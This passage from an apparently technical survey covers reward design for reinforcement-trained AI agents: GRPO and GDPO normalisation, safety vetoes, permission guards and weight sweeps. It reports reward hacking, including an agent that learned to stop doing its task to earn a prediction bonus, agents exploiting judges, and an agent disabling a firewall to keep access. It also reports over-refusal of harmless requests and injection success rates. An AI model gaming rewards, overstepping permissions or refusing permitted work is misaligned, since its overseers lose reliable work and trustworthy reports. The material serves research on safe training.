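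R = P_h × P_f × (R_s + R_c − P_r)

A classifier assigns the rewards R_s for a safe answer and R_c for answering a harmless request instead of refusing it. On a harmful request, a safe response earns R_s = 1.5 and R_c does not apply. On a harmless request that sounds dangerous, R_s is up to 0.5 and R_c up to 1. The penalty P_r is 0.4 for each faulty look-up, such as one with a missing argument. P_h becomes zero if the model presents invented rules as if it had looked them up, and P_f becomes zero if there is a serious format error.

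These are the possible rewards for a harmful request:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe, no faults | 1.5 |
| Safe, one faulty look-up | 1.1 |
| Safe, but with an invented look-up | 0 |
| Unsafe, no other faults | 0 |
| Unsafe, one faulty look-up | −0.4 |

A good answer can make up for a clumsy look-up but not for an invented one, which cancels the reward. Cancelling the reward also limits how much a model can lose. A model that is about to give an unsafe answer loses no further reward by inventing a look-up, and if its look-ups were faulty, a format error would raise its reward from −0.4 to zero. Multiplying by zero gives the worst outcome only if the rest of the reward cannot be negative. It also gives the same reward however many violations occurred, whereas subtracting an amount for each one still favours the rollout with the fewest.

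Subtracting a penalty can also cause problems under GRPO, because normalisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large update, as with the rubric scores in C-GRPO. The model tended to look up rules even when it didn't need them, so Wang and colleagues tried a small penalty of 0.1 for look-ups on harmless requests. In fewer than 50 training steps, the model stopped looking up rules for such requests. The final method leaves the reward unchanged and gives more weight to whichever behaviour is rarer in the group, looking up rules or not looking them up.

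Another possibility is to apply the penalty after the comparison. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, train an agent to talk with a simulated dementia patient. The agent does not use tools of the kind discussed so far, but the method, T²-GRPO, would work for any rollout. It scores conversations on five channels: progress with the care task, manner, the patient's final state, and changes in distress and in resistance. Each channel ranks the rollouts from −1 to 1, and the sum is the performance advantage. A separate judge checks for violations, such as endorsing something unsafe or coercing a patient who is becoming more upset. The advantage then becomes

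A = performance advantage, if there is no violation
A = −λ, if there is one

Song and colleagues argue that "safety failures cannot be traded against task progress", and they object to a normalised safety channel. If safety were a sixth ranking from −1 to 1, a rollout could come last on safety and first on the other five, for a total of 4, and training would strongly reinforce the violation.

The veto also avoids the distortion that a large penalty causes in an ordinary GRPO group. The earlier example had two honest correct answers, one honest wrong answer and one correct answer from a detected shortcut. A penalty of 6 on the shortcut gave the wrong answer a positive advantage. With the veto, advantages are first computed from correctness alone, so the three correct answers each get 0.33 and the wrong one gets −1. The veto then replaces the shortcut's 0.33 with −λ. If every rollout in a group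 contains a violation, each gets −λ and training discourages them all, whereas equal penalties inside the reward would cancel out.

The paper also states that every rollout with a violation ends up below every clean one. As written, the formula guarantees this only if λ is greater than 5, because a clean rollout that comes last on all five channels gets −5. The veto has no effect on rollouts whose violations the judge misses, so they keep their full performance advantage.

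### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Wang and colleagues give the example "How do I beat my wife in checkers?". A model fine-tuned on reasoning about safety rules treated this as possible harassment and refused to help, while the ASCL model looked up the rules, determined that they didn't apply and gave advice on the game. An agent can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so safety scores mean little unless over-refusal is measured too.

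The SafeSearch agent refused 12.1% of 300 harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 1.0% for the agent trained on correctness alone. When trained without the helpfulness score, the SafeSearch agent refused 27.3%, so the score prevented more than half of the refusals that the safety reward would otherwise have caused.

ASCL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average share of safe responses from 65.7% to 98.9%, while average over-refusal across five tests stayed at 6.0%. Over-refusal fell from 19.8% to 6.0% on OR-Bench-Hard but rose on the other four tests, for instance from 3.2% to 7.6% on XSTest. The harmless requests used in training came from a larger set in the OR-Bench family, so the model seems to have learned that benchmark's style of request better than the general distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

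The results also depend on the starting model. The table gives Agarwal and colleagues' percentages before and after training. The refusal percentages are from AgentHarm, which pairs each malicious task with a similar harmless one, and the last two columns are from Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Successful direct injections | Completed harmless tasks |
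|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 → 87 | 13 → 15 | 55 → 42 | 90 → 84 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86 → 89 | 13 → 23 | 46 → 29 | 44 → 85 |
| Phi-4 | 94 → 88 | 43 → 19 | 19 → 28 | 78 → 91 |

Before training, Phi-4 refused almost half of the harmless tasks. Training corrected this but also made the model less safe by every measure in the table. Agarwal and colleagues describe such results as training adapting to each model's main weakness. The results could equally mean that the reward moves every model towards a similar balance between refusing harmful tasks and accepting harmless ones, wherever it starts. After training, the three models refuse 87–89% of harmful tasks and 15–23% of harmless ones. Training a very cautious model with a reward intended to improve safety may therefore make it less safe.

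Qwen3's completion rate nearly doubled, although it refused more of AgentHarm's harmless tasks. Its average turn on those tasks shrank from 1,172 tokens to 262, and much of the gain apparently came from the model no longer getting stuck in long reasoning. The length penalty probably contributed to this, so the safety judgements don't account for all of the improvement.

### Enforcing permissions outside the agent

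Rewards make unsafe behaviour rarer but don't rule it out. In the RUBAS experiments, 47.3% of the direct injections in Agent Security Bench still succeeded against the trained Qwen3-8B agent. This is the main argument for enforcing permissions in the software around the agent. A program that never passes on a delete command will stop the deletion whatever the agent has learned. Some dangers lie in the surrounding software itself, where no reward for the agent can fix them. Sha and colleagues mention a flaw in AutoGPT, an open-source agent program, that was disclosed in 2025 and leaked access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub.

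Fixed permissions work less well when the same call is safe in one situation and dangerous in another. In such cases, a guard model can examine each step. One such guard, ToolSafe (Mou et al., 2026), checks a tool call before the agent carries it out and gives the agent feedback, so it can change its plan instead of having to stop.

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, by removing dangerous tools from the list before the agent chooses one. It runs on the server that supplies the tools, through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator tools disables a firewall to keep its access. Without the tool for disabling the firewall, the agent opens only the ports it needs. SafeMCP predicts the state each call will lead to and which tools would be dangerous in that state. It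 also blocks any call that would itself lead to an unsafe state.

The filter is a language model trained with a multi-term reward. It can leave an unsafe tool in the list or remove a safe one. Rewarding only an exactly correct list would treat a single mistake as a complete failure, so the training uses a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which gives most weight to the larger of the two errors. Suppose one list keeps 50% of the unsafe tools and removes 10% of the safe ones, while another keeps 30% of the unsafe tools and removes 30% of the safe ones. An equally weighted sum would rate the two lists the same, but this method prefers the second. Estimating the best attainable value of each objective is usually difficult with this method, but here the ideal is zero errors of both kinds. The designer still has to decide whether the errors are equally serious, since keeping an unsafe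 tool could cause a disaster, while removing a safe one may only slow the agent down.

Supporters of safety rewards reply that enforcement and training serve different purposes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an external guard doesn't shape how the agent plans. The guard can stop a bad call, but the agent doesn't learn from it when to ask the user or how to find a safe alternative. Enforcement also misses harm that requires no forbidden call. When Zhan and colleagues blocked unsafe queries for the agent trained on correctness alone, harmful answers on RRB fell only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents instead lowered the rate to 31.7%. The agent could still write harmful answers from its own knowledge or from pages that looked harmless.

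The penalty and the guard can also reinforce each other. If training reduces dangerous attempts to 2% of rollouts and a guard misses 10% of those, dangerous calls get through in 0.2% of rollouts, provided the failures are independent. They may not be if the guard is the same model that judged the training, because the agent will have learned to produce the violations that this model misses. With a guard but no penalty, the agent loses no reward for a blocked attempt, so by the earlier calculation of when a shortcut is worth taking, it is free to keep trying until it finds a gap.

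### What simulated tools can show

Most of these agents trained with simulated tools, because an agent learning with real ones could delete real files. Simulation lets researchers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times and record every tool call. Because they designed the situation, they also know the right response in advance. Simulated tools are therefore well suited to comparing rewards, as RUBAS did with the rule-based reward and the guard model.

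Good results with one set of simulated tools may not carry over even to another simulated set. Sha and colleagues' agents improved on the researchers' own safety and utility tests but did worse on public tool-calling tests. For RUBAS, a language model wrote the code for 805 tools, 565 of which took their names from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark the researchers later used to test the agent. They didn't reuse the benchmark's test requests, but training with its tool names may still have given the agent an advantage. None of the tool names came from AgentHarm, so this problem doesn't affect the drop in risk on that benchmark, from 52.9 to zero for Qwen3-8B.

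A simulation also contains only the consequences its designers thought of. A simulated delete command can return "success" without breaking other programs that needed the file. In SafeSearch, the search engine searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where detailed instructions for crimes are rarer than on the open web. An agent might learn to avoid obviously dangerous calls and still cause damage through a call that looked harmless in training.

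Approval is even harder to simulate. In the experiments of Sha and colleagues, the simulated user answered "yes" or "no" at random. The agent could learn to wait for an answer and obey it, but the answer did not depend on whether the action was wise. A real user may approve a request without reading it, or ask exactly what the agent will delete. During training, the agent got no practice in explaining a risk well enough for a user to decide whether to approve the action.

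Simulated tests also can't show how often an agent will do harm in practice, because that depends on what people ask it to do. An agent trained mostly on harmful tasks may receive very few of them in an office, where needless refusals would be the more common failure. Loye and colleagues call for tests with live tools and real users' instructions. They also recommend that anyone deploying such an agent monitor it and require human confirmation for high-impact actions.

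## Experiments that vary the weights and the way terms are combined

The weights in published rewards range from 0.01 for SafeSearch's query score to 3.0 for Lucy's ratio of page visits to searches. A term's weight is a poor measure of how strongly it influences training, because GRPO rescales the total reward in every group. A term with a fixed weight can therefore dominate one update and have almost no effect on the next.

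### Written and effective weights

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a question. Four are correct and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and the last is wrong and includes an unsafe operation, so it earns −10. The group's mean reward is −0.75 and its standard deviation is 3.53. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the difference between a correct answer and a wrong but safe one to 1 / 3.53 = 0.28. Without the penalty, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the difference would be 2.

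| Rollout | No penalty | Unsafe total of −1 | Unsafe total of −10 | Each term normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (four) | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.50 | +1.38 |
| Wrong (three) | −1.00 | −0.54 | +0.21 | −0.62 |
| Wrong and unsafe (one) | −1.00 | −1.98 | −2.62 | −3.65 |
| Difference between correct and wrong | 2.00 | 1.44 | 0.28 | 2.00 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 discourages the unsafe rollout only a third more strongly. The increase mainly weakens the training signal for correctness.

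A short formula shows where the influence goes. Let σ_k be the standard deviation of term k within the group, σ_total that of the whole reward, and z_k a rollout's score on term k after subtracting the mean and dividing by σ_k. The GRPO advantage is then

A = Σ (w_k σ_k / σ_total) × z_k

The expression in brackets is the term's effective weight. In the example with a penalty of 10, it is 0.14 for correctness and 0.94 for safety. In a group with no unsafe rollouts, it is 1 for correctness and 0 for safety. If the rollouts in a group differ on only one term, that term has an effective weight of 1, however small its written weight.

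The distortion affects only groups that contain a violation. If 10% of rollouts are unsafe, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one unsafe rollout, and if 2% are unsafe, 15% do. A large penalty therefore interferes more with learning to answer correctly early in training than later, once the agent has become safer.

### Normalising each term before adding

The last column of the table shows the result of normalising correctness and safety separately, then adding them. This restores the full difference of 2 between correct and wrong answers, but it also removes the effect of the penalty's size. The unsafe rollout's safety score is −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 10, because the normalisation cancels any constant factor.

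With separate normalisation, the penalty for each violating rollout shrinks as more rollouts in the group commit the same violation. If k of G rollouts commit it, each gets −√((G − k) / k). In a group of eight, this is −2.65 for a single offender, −1 for each of four, −0.38 for each of seven, and zero when all eight offend. Training therefore does least to discourage a violation that the agent commits almost every time.

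Scoring rollouts relative to their group can also misrepresent severity. Suppose that in a group of eight, six rollouts are clean, one commits a minor violation worth −1 and one commits a severe violation worth −10. The severe violation gets a safety score of −2.63, but the minor one gets +0.11 because −1 is above the group's average. If each violation were instead the only one in its own group of eight, both would get −2.65.

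Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, developed separate normalisation into a training method at the chip maker NVIDIA. Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) has three steps:

1. Normalise each reward term within its group.
2. Multiply the normalised terms by their weights and add them.
3. Normalise the sums again over the whole training batch, which contains many groups, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

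The weights are applied after the group normalisation, so a designer can restore the effect of severity by giving severe violations their own term with a weight of, say, 10. However, the third step then weakens the correctness signal across the whole batch. If half the answers in every group are correct and one group in twenty contains a single severe violation, the difference between correct and wrong answers falls from 2 to about 0.8 in every group, including those with no violation. The third step can't simply be dropped, because some runs without it failed to converge.

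### What GDPO preserves

Liu and colleagues didn't design GDPO for penalties. Their concern is that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups with quite different rewards. Take two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a valid citation. If one rollout earns both rewards and the other earns neither, GRPO gives them +1 and −1. If the better rollout earns only one of the rewards, GRPO still gives +1 and −1. Before the batch step, GDPO gives ±2 in the first case and ±1 in the second. (The paper divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, so its figures are 1.41 and 0.71.)

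In larger groups, GDPO can also change which rollout ranks higher. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct without a citation, two have valid citations but wrong answers, and one has neither. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each +0.58. GDPO gives +0.73 to the correct rollout and +0.42 to the two with citations, because correct answers are rarer than valid citations in this group. Under GDPO, equal weights therefore favour whichever behaviour the agent currently gets right less often.

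Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantages each method can produce and treat a higher count as a more precise training signal. But extra distinctions help only if they match what the designer wants, and GDPO doesn't preserve all of them. In one of the paper's examples, two of three rollouts earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. Each reward's normalised scores are non-zero, but the two sets of scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and every advantage is zero, although the paper says that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here.

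### Tool calling with and without the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen models on 4,000 tool-calling examples, with four rollouts per question. The format reward was 0 or 1. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference. The table shows scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

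| Model | Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| | GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| | GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9 | 58.4 |
| | GRPO | 39.2 | 81.6 |
| | GDPO | 40.9 | 82.2 |

GDPO has a modest advantage in every column. More surprisingly, the version in the third row, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, learned to call tools almost as accurately as ordinary GRPO but never produced the required format.

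This is probably partly because a rollout can gain up to six points from correctness but only one from format. When all four rollouts in a group tie on correctness, dividing by the standard deviation gives format an effective weight of 1, which pushes the model strongly towards the right layout. Without the division, format never gets this boost, which could explain why the model learned the format slowly, but not why it ended below the untrained model's 4.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to unstable training.

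GDPO puts both terms on the same scale, which effectively raises the weight of the format term. The paper doesn't report a GRPO run with a higher format weight, which would have shown whether GDPO's gain came from separate normalisation or just from a better balance between the terms.

### Lowering a weight without changing behaviour

In its most detailed weight sweep, *GDPO* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The correctness weight stayed at 1, while the length weight took four values from 1.0 to 0.25. A second set of runs added a gate, so that only correct answers could earn the length reward.

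The table shows results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of responses over the limit. Before training, 55.4% of the model's answers were correct and 85.6% of its responses exceeded the limit.

| Length weight | Plain, GRPO | Plain, GDPO | Gated, GRPO | Gated, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
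| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

With the plain reward, halving the length weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and stayed below 5% even then. All eight runs with the plain reward scored lower on AIME than the untrained model. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model maximises the easier reward first, almost regardless of that reward's weight. During a smaller model's training, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

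The trade-off between length and accuracy suggests why the weight mattered so little. Suppose a shorter response lowers the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 30%. Under the plain reward, shortening raises the expected reward whenever the length weight exceeds 0.1, so weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 all favour the shorter response. If shortening lowers the chance by 35 percentage points, weights of 1.0 and 0.5 still favour it, but 0.25 does not. On a problem the model can't solve at all, any positive weight favours a short wrong answer.

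With the gate, a short response's expected reward is its chance of being correct times 1 + w, where w is the length weight. In the first example, shortening raises the expected reward when 0.3 × (1 + w) exceeds 0.4, so w must be above one third. On a problem that the model solves 50% of the time with a long response and 15% with a short one, shortening doesn't raise the expected reward at any of the four weights. On an unsolvable problem, length no longer affects the reward. More of the problems therefore have their switching point within the range of weights that Liu and colleagues tried.

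They report that gated runs respond more predictably to the weight. The share of long responses on AIME rises each time the weight is lowered, as expected, but the increases are far from proportional. With GDPO, most of the change comes between 1.0 and 0.75, and the three lower weights give nearly identical results. Someone who wanted about 20% of responses to exceed the limit would still have to find the right weight by trial and error.

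The gate raised accuracy in all eight comparisons on AIME but also led to many more long responses. GDPO balanced accuracy and length better than GRPO. Over five mathematics benchmarks, GRPO with a gated weight of 0.5 and GDPO with a gated weight of 1.0 both averaged 70.4% correct, but GRPO exceeded the length limit in 17.1% of responses and GDPO in 4.9%.

In a coding experiment, adding a third reward for running without errors reduced the share of CodeContests programs that crashed or failed to compile from 14.1% to 3.9% with GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% with GDPO. With GDPO, it also lowered the share of passed tests on all four benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points. With three rewards, GDPO no longer passed more tests than GRPO overall, but it still produced fewer long responses and fewer faulty programs.

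A length limit is a convenient test case because a model can always satisfy it by stopping early, just as it can with a budget for tool calls. With an evidence term, the agent may search well and find nothing, and a judge model may score the result wrongly, so changing the weight may matter more than it did for length. The reason for the gate probably still applies, because an ungated citation bonus also rewards the agent on questions it can't answer, as C-GRPO's rubric did without its gate.

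### A small bonus that took over training

When every rollout in a group fails, the effective weight of a minor term can rise to 1. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, traced a complete collapse of training to this effect. The agents worked on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted simple features of what it would see next, such as its location. A program checked the prediction, and the agent received

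λ × (accuracy of this prediction − accuracy of the previous one)

with λ = 0.1. Over a whole rollout the differences largely cancel, so the bonus can add at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. It looks like the potential-based shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The theorem doesn't apply, however, because the potential depends on the agent's own predictions and not only on the state of the environment.

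The 4-billion-parameter agent improved for a while, then got steadily worse. By the end its predictions were perfect, but it used all 50 steps in every rollout and almost never completed a task. It had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Agents with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters collapsed too. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle in theories of the brain: why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.

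This happens because λ, the weight on the bonus, can cancel out when advantages are normalised by the group's standard deviation. When all the rollouts in a group fail, they get the same task reward, and nearly all the remaining variation can come from the bonus. Suppose four failed rollouts have bonuses of 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0. Their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If λ were ten times smaller, the bonuses would be 0.010, 0.005, 0.005 and 0, but the advantages would be the same. Wang tested λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less.

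The training program amplified the effect further. It treated each step as a separate sample and normalised over all the steps in a group, of which there could be up to 200. With 200 samples, a single unusual one can get an advantage of about 14, whereas with four the maximum is below 2. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every rollout had failed. In the outcome version of GRPO, the bonuses would also cancel over the rollout before normalisation, but they don't when each step is scored separately.

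The next table compares ways of using the same prediction bonus with the 4-billion-parameter agent. Success rates are averages over the last six checks during training.

| Prediction bonus | Normalisation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No | Mean and standard deviation | 49.5% |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation | 1.0% |
| Yes | The same, without groups in which every rollout failed | 39.6% |
| Yes | Each term separately, as in GDPO | 31.2% |
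| Yes | Mean only | 51.6% |
| No | Mean only | 52.6% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation was enough to prevent the collapse, but the agent did just as well without the bonus. Separate normalisation also prevented the collapse but left the agent well below the baseline. In a final test on 140 games, two runs of that version completed 27.9% and 32.1%, while the three baseline runs averaged 44.1%. With separate normalisation, a smaller λ does reduce the bonus's influence, because λ is applied after the normalisation. But when every rollout in a group fails, the group still pushes the agent towards predictable places rather than towards the task.

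Small terms aren't always this harmful. The baseline agent also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, under the same normalisation, and didn't collapse. Avoiding invalid actions helps the agent complete the task, whereas staying in one place prevents it from doing so. Wang also replaced the prediction bonus with random noise of the same variance, which the agent couldn't influence. Success fell to 23.4%, but the agent didn't get stuck in a useless routine. An irrelevant bonus therefore obscures the task reward with random variation, and if the agent can control the bonus, it may learn to earn that instead.

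Wang proposes a warning sign: a minor term that keeps varying within groups while the main reward is tied. A bonus for stated confidence stopped varying because the agent soon earned it every time, and it did no measurable harm. By this criterion, a check for valid citation identifiers is fairly safe once nearly every rollout passes it. A reward for the number of citations is riskier, because the agent can always add another one. Wang didn't test either of these citation terms. Most versions were trained only once, on a quarter of the usual training budget for ALFWorld, so differences of a few points mean little. However, the collapse occurred in all eleven runs that kept the bonus with ordinary normalisation and no safeguard.

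### Two opposite results from the same change

Removing the division by the standard deviation badly damaged format compliance in the tool-calling experiment but fixed the agent's behaviour in Wang's. Effective weight explains much of this difference, because dividing by the standard deviation strengthens any minor term that still varies when the main term is tied. This helped the tool-calling model learn the required format, but in Wang's experiment the agent could maximise the minor term by giving up on the task.

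For a grounded agent, the choice depends on whether the evidence score should count when the answer is wrong. If an honest, well-researched wrong answer is better than a careless one, the agent can learn something useful from groups of wrong answers, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that training signal strong. But if the agent can easily earn the score without doing research, it learns from the same groups to exploit the score, and lowering the evidence weight has no effect on them under ordinary GRPO. Gating the evidence term on correctness removes it from these groups.

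### When extra emphasis backfires

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving one quality the largest weight in the reward can lower that quality. Their models turn a written description of a business process into a diagram. A program scores each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it follows the notation's rules), readability and meaning (how closely it matches a reference diagram). An output that isn't a valid diagram gets −1. The training method is closely related to GRPO and normalises the total reward in the same way, with four outputs per description.

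The table compares equal weights with weights of 3:1:1 in favour of each quality in turn. All these models had supervised training first. The last column gives the number of valid diagrams for 105 test descriptions, and the other scores are averages over the valid ones only.

| Model | Emphasis | Syntax | Readability | Meaning | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | None | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
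| | Syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| | Readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| | Meaning | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | None | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| | Syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| | Readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| | Meaning | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

With Llama, each emphasis lowered the score it was supposed to improve. With Qwen, only the emphasis on readability worked as intended, and the emphasis on meaning mostly improved readability. Rombach and colleagues suggest that comparisons within a group become noisy when one term dominates and the outputs hardly differ on it. They also note that readability is the easiest quality to improve, because a simpler diagram scores higher whatever the description says. They recommend equal weights by default.

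The paper's own data give a reason to be careful with this advice. It reports results for two programs that implement the equal-weight reward and should give identical scores. With Llama, the two versions reached 0.926 and 0.869 on syntax. When training began without the supervised stage, they reached 0.664 and 0.839, a larger difference than most of the effects attributed to the weights. In that setting, the reward that emphasised meaning reached 0.867 on syntax and beat the 0.664 version on all three qualities. The paper's significance tests measure variation between test descriptions, not between training runs, and each setting had only one run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such training is unstable, but weaker evidence that the 3:1:1 weights caused the failures.

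Rombach and colleagues also removed the penalty for invalid outputs by raising it from −1 to 0. Llama's scores hardly changed, but Qwen unexpectedly began to produce almost the same small diagram for every description. As a result, its syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and its readability rose from 0.923 to 0.964. It also produced slightly more valid diagrams than with the penalty (104 against 101), so the penalty wasn't needed for validity. Rombach and colleagues think the penalty preserved variety, since different processes need different valid structures.

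Normalisation may offer a simpler explanation. Suppose three valid diagrams score 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 and the fourth output is invalid. The best valid diagram's advantage exceeds the worst's by 0.31 if the invalid output scores 0, but by only 0.13 if it scores −1. The penalty therefore weakens the incentive to score higher, including on simplicity, where high scores are easy to get, in every group with an invalid output. This wouldn't explain why Llama was unaffected. The paper says Llama rarely produced invalid diagrams after supervised training, but its table shows that only 36 of Llama's 105 outputs were valid at that point, compared with 78 for Qwen.

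### Weights that follow the agent's progress

A designer can let a rule adjust a weight during training, as Proof-of-Use does when it shifts its answer reward from support towards correctness. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule to train a judge model rather than an agent with tools. The model writes a discussion between several imagined evaluators, then picks the better of two responses. The reward has four terms, which score the verdict, the quality of the discussion, whether discussing was worthwhile, and the format.

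Each term has a target. At regular intervals, the program compares the term's average score with the target and computes

proposed weight = current weight × (1 + a × (target − average score))

The program uses a larger value of a for terms below their target than for terms above it, so weights rise faster than they fall. It keeps the proposed weight between a minimum and a maximum, then moves the current weight part of the way towards the proposed one. For example, if a is 1 and a term has a target of 0.9 and an average of 0.5, the proposed weight is 1.4 times the current one. Moving a tenth of the way raises the weight by 4%.

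The ablation tests the rule with both kinds of normalisation. Figures are accuracy in per cent on two benchmarks for judge models.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5 | 84.0 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 90.0 | 85.6 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| GDPO, adaptive weights | 91.3 | 87.5 |

Adaptive weights added 1.6 to 2.6 points, and separate normalisation 1.0 to 2.3. With fixed weights and ordinary GRPO, the judge did worse on RewardBench after reinforcement learning than after supervised training alone. But the comparison includes only one set of fixed weights. Fixing the weights at the values the rule eventually reached would have shown whether the adjustment itself matters or the original weights were just poor.

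Qian and colleagues argue against keeping a fixed weight on a term that nearly every rollout satisfies, because the term no longer provides a signal. With separate normalisation, this is only partly true. The term has no effect in most groups, but when one rollout in eight fails the format check, that rollout still gets the full advantage of −2.65. Lowering the weight reduces this occasional large penalty, which may be part of the benefit.

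The rule works much like the learned multiplier in constrained training and has similar weaknesses. If the agent learns to fool the citation judge, the average score passes the target and the weight falls, even though the citations are no better. If many questions have no good sources, the target may be unreachable, and the weight then climbs to its maximum. The designer also has to choose more numbers, including a target for every term.

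Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AWPO*, adjust the mixture separately for every group, and their models do call tools. The outcome reward checks the format and compares the call with a reference. A judge model adds a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The program computes one advantage from the outcome reward alone (A_out) and one from the sum of both rewards (A_mix), then combines them:

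A = (1 − m) × A_out + m × A_mix

m = σ_mix / (σ_out + σ_mix)

Here σ_out and σ_mix are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group. If they are 0.4 and 0.5, m is 0.56. The judge's score therefore counts for more when the outcomes are similar. The program sets m to zero when the group's average outcome reaches the maximum, or when m exceeds a cap meant to limit the damage from errors by the judge. It also gives more weight to questions of medium difficulty, and it limits policy changes more tightly when the judge's score has more influence.

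Lin and colleagues say that the method brings in the reasoning score when the outcome reward hardly varies, but the cap as printed can prevent this. In a group where every outcome is the same, σ_out is zero and m is almost exactly 1, so any cap noticeably below 1 switches the reasoning score off. The agent then learns nothing from such a group, where the score could have helped most, but the cap also protects it from the kind of collapse Wang describes.

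The ablation reports accuracy on BFCL tasks that take several turns.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| GRPO, outcome reward only | 15.5 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| AWPO | 18.6 | 52.1 | 40.5 |
| … with a plain sum of both rewards | 15.5 | 48.1 | 38.1 |
| … without the weighting by difficulty | 15.6 | 44.6 | 38.6 |
| … without the adjustable limit on policy changes | 15.9 | 47.3 | 39.6 |

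The adaptive mixture beat the plain sum by 2.4 to 4.0 points. With the 4-billion-parameter model, weighting by difficulty, which is separate from how the two rewards are combined, contributed at least as much. Reinforcement learning on outcomes alone made that model worse, so much of AWPO's advantage there comes from avoiding that decline. On single-turn tasks the gains were small or absent. On one set of these tasks, the smallest model scored lower with the full method (70.3%) than with the plain sum (72.3%).

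### Weights on evidence and safety terms

None of these five studies varies the weight of a term for evidence, citations or unsafe operations, and none trains an agent under a constraint with a learned multiplier. Safe RLHF learned such a multiplier, but for a chat model without tools. The closest result on a safety weight comes from SafeSearch, which compared several positive query weights with zero. The comparison suggests that the term is worth including but doesn't identify the best weight.

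The sweeps over the reward for abstaining more closely resemble a grounded agent's problem. A designer who tries only two or three weights can easily miss a jump like Granite's sudden switch to abstaining, or choose a weight on the wrong side of it.

A useful sweep over an evidence weight would record, along with the final scores, how often all the rollouts in a group tie on correctness and how much of each group's variation comes from the evidence term. Wang notes that a program could monitor such shares, but logged only batch averages. Without these figures, a weight that worked in one experiment is hard to reuse in another. An evidence weight of 0.2 may matter only among correct answers on easy questions, but can determine nearly every update on very hard ones.

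## Audits of released models and developers' own accounts of training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers trained small models and published the rewards they used. Developers of widely used models rarely publish reward formulas or weights. But outsiders can compare versions of a model from before and after training, and developers describe some of what they reward and penalise.

### A pre-registered study of fabricated citations

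In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training makes language models more likely to invent sources. The models had no search tools, so they were not grounded agents and had to produce every citation from memory. Naboulsi also cites Magesh and colleagues' finding that commercial legal research tools hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time even with retrieval.

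The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Each field contributed 100 questions of each of three kinds:

- **Known-real:** the source exists and is well known, so a capable model should be able to name it.
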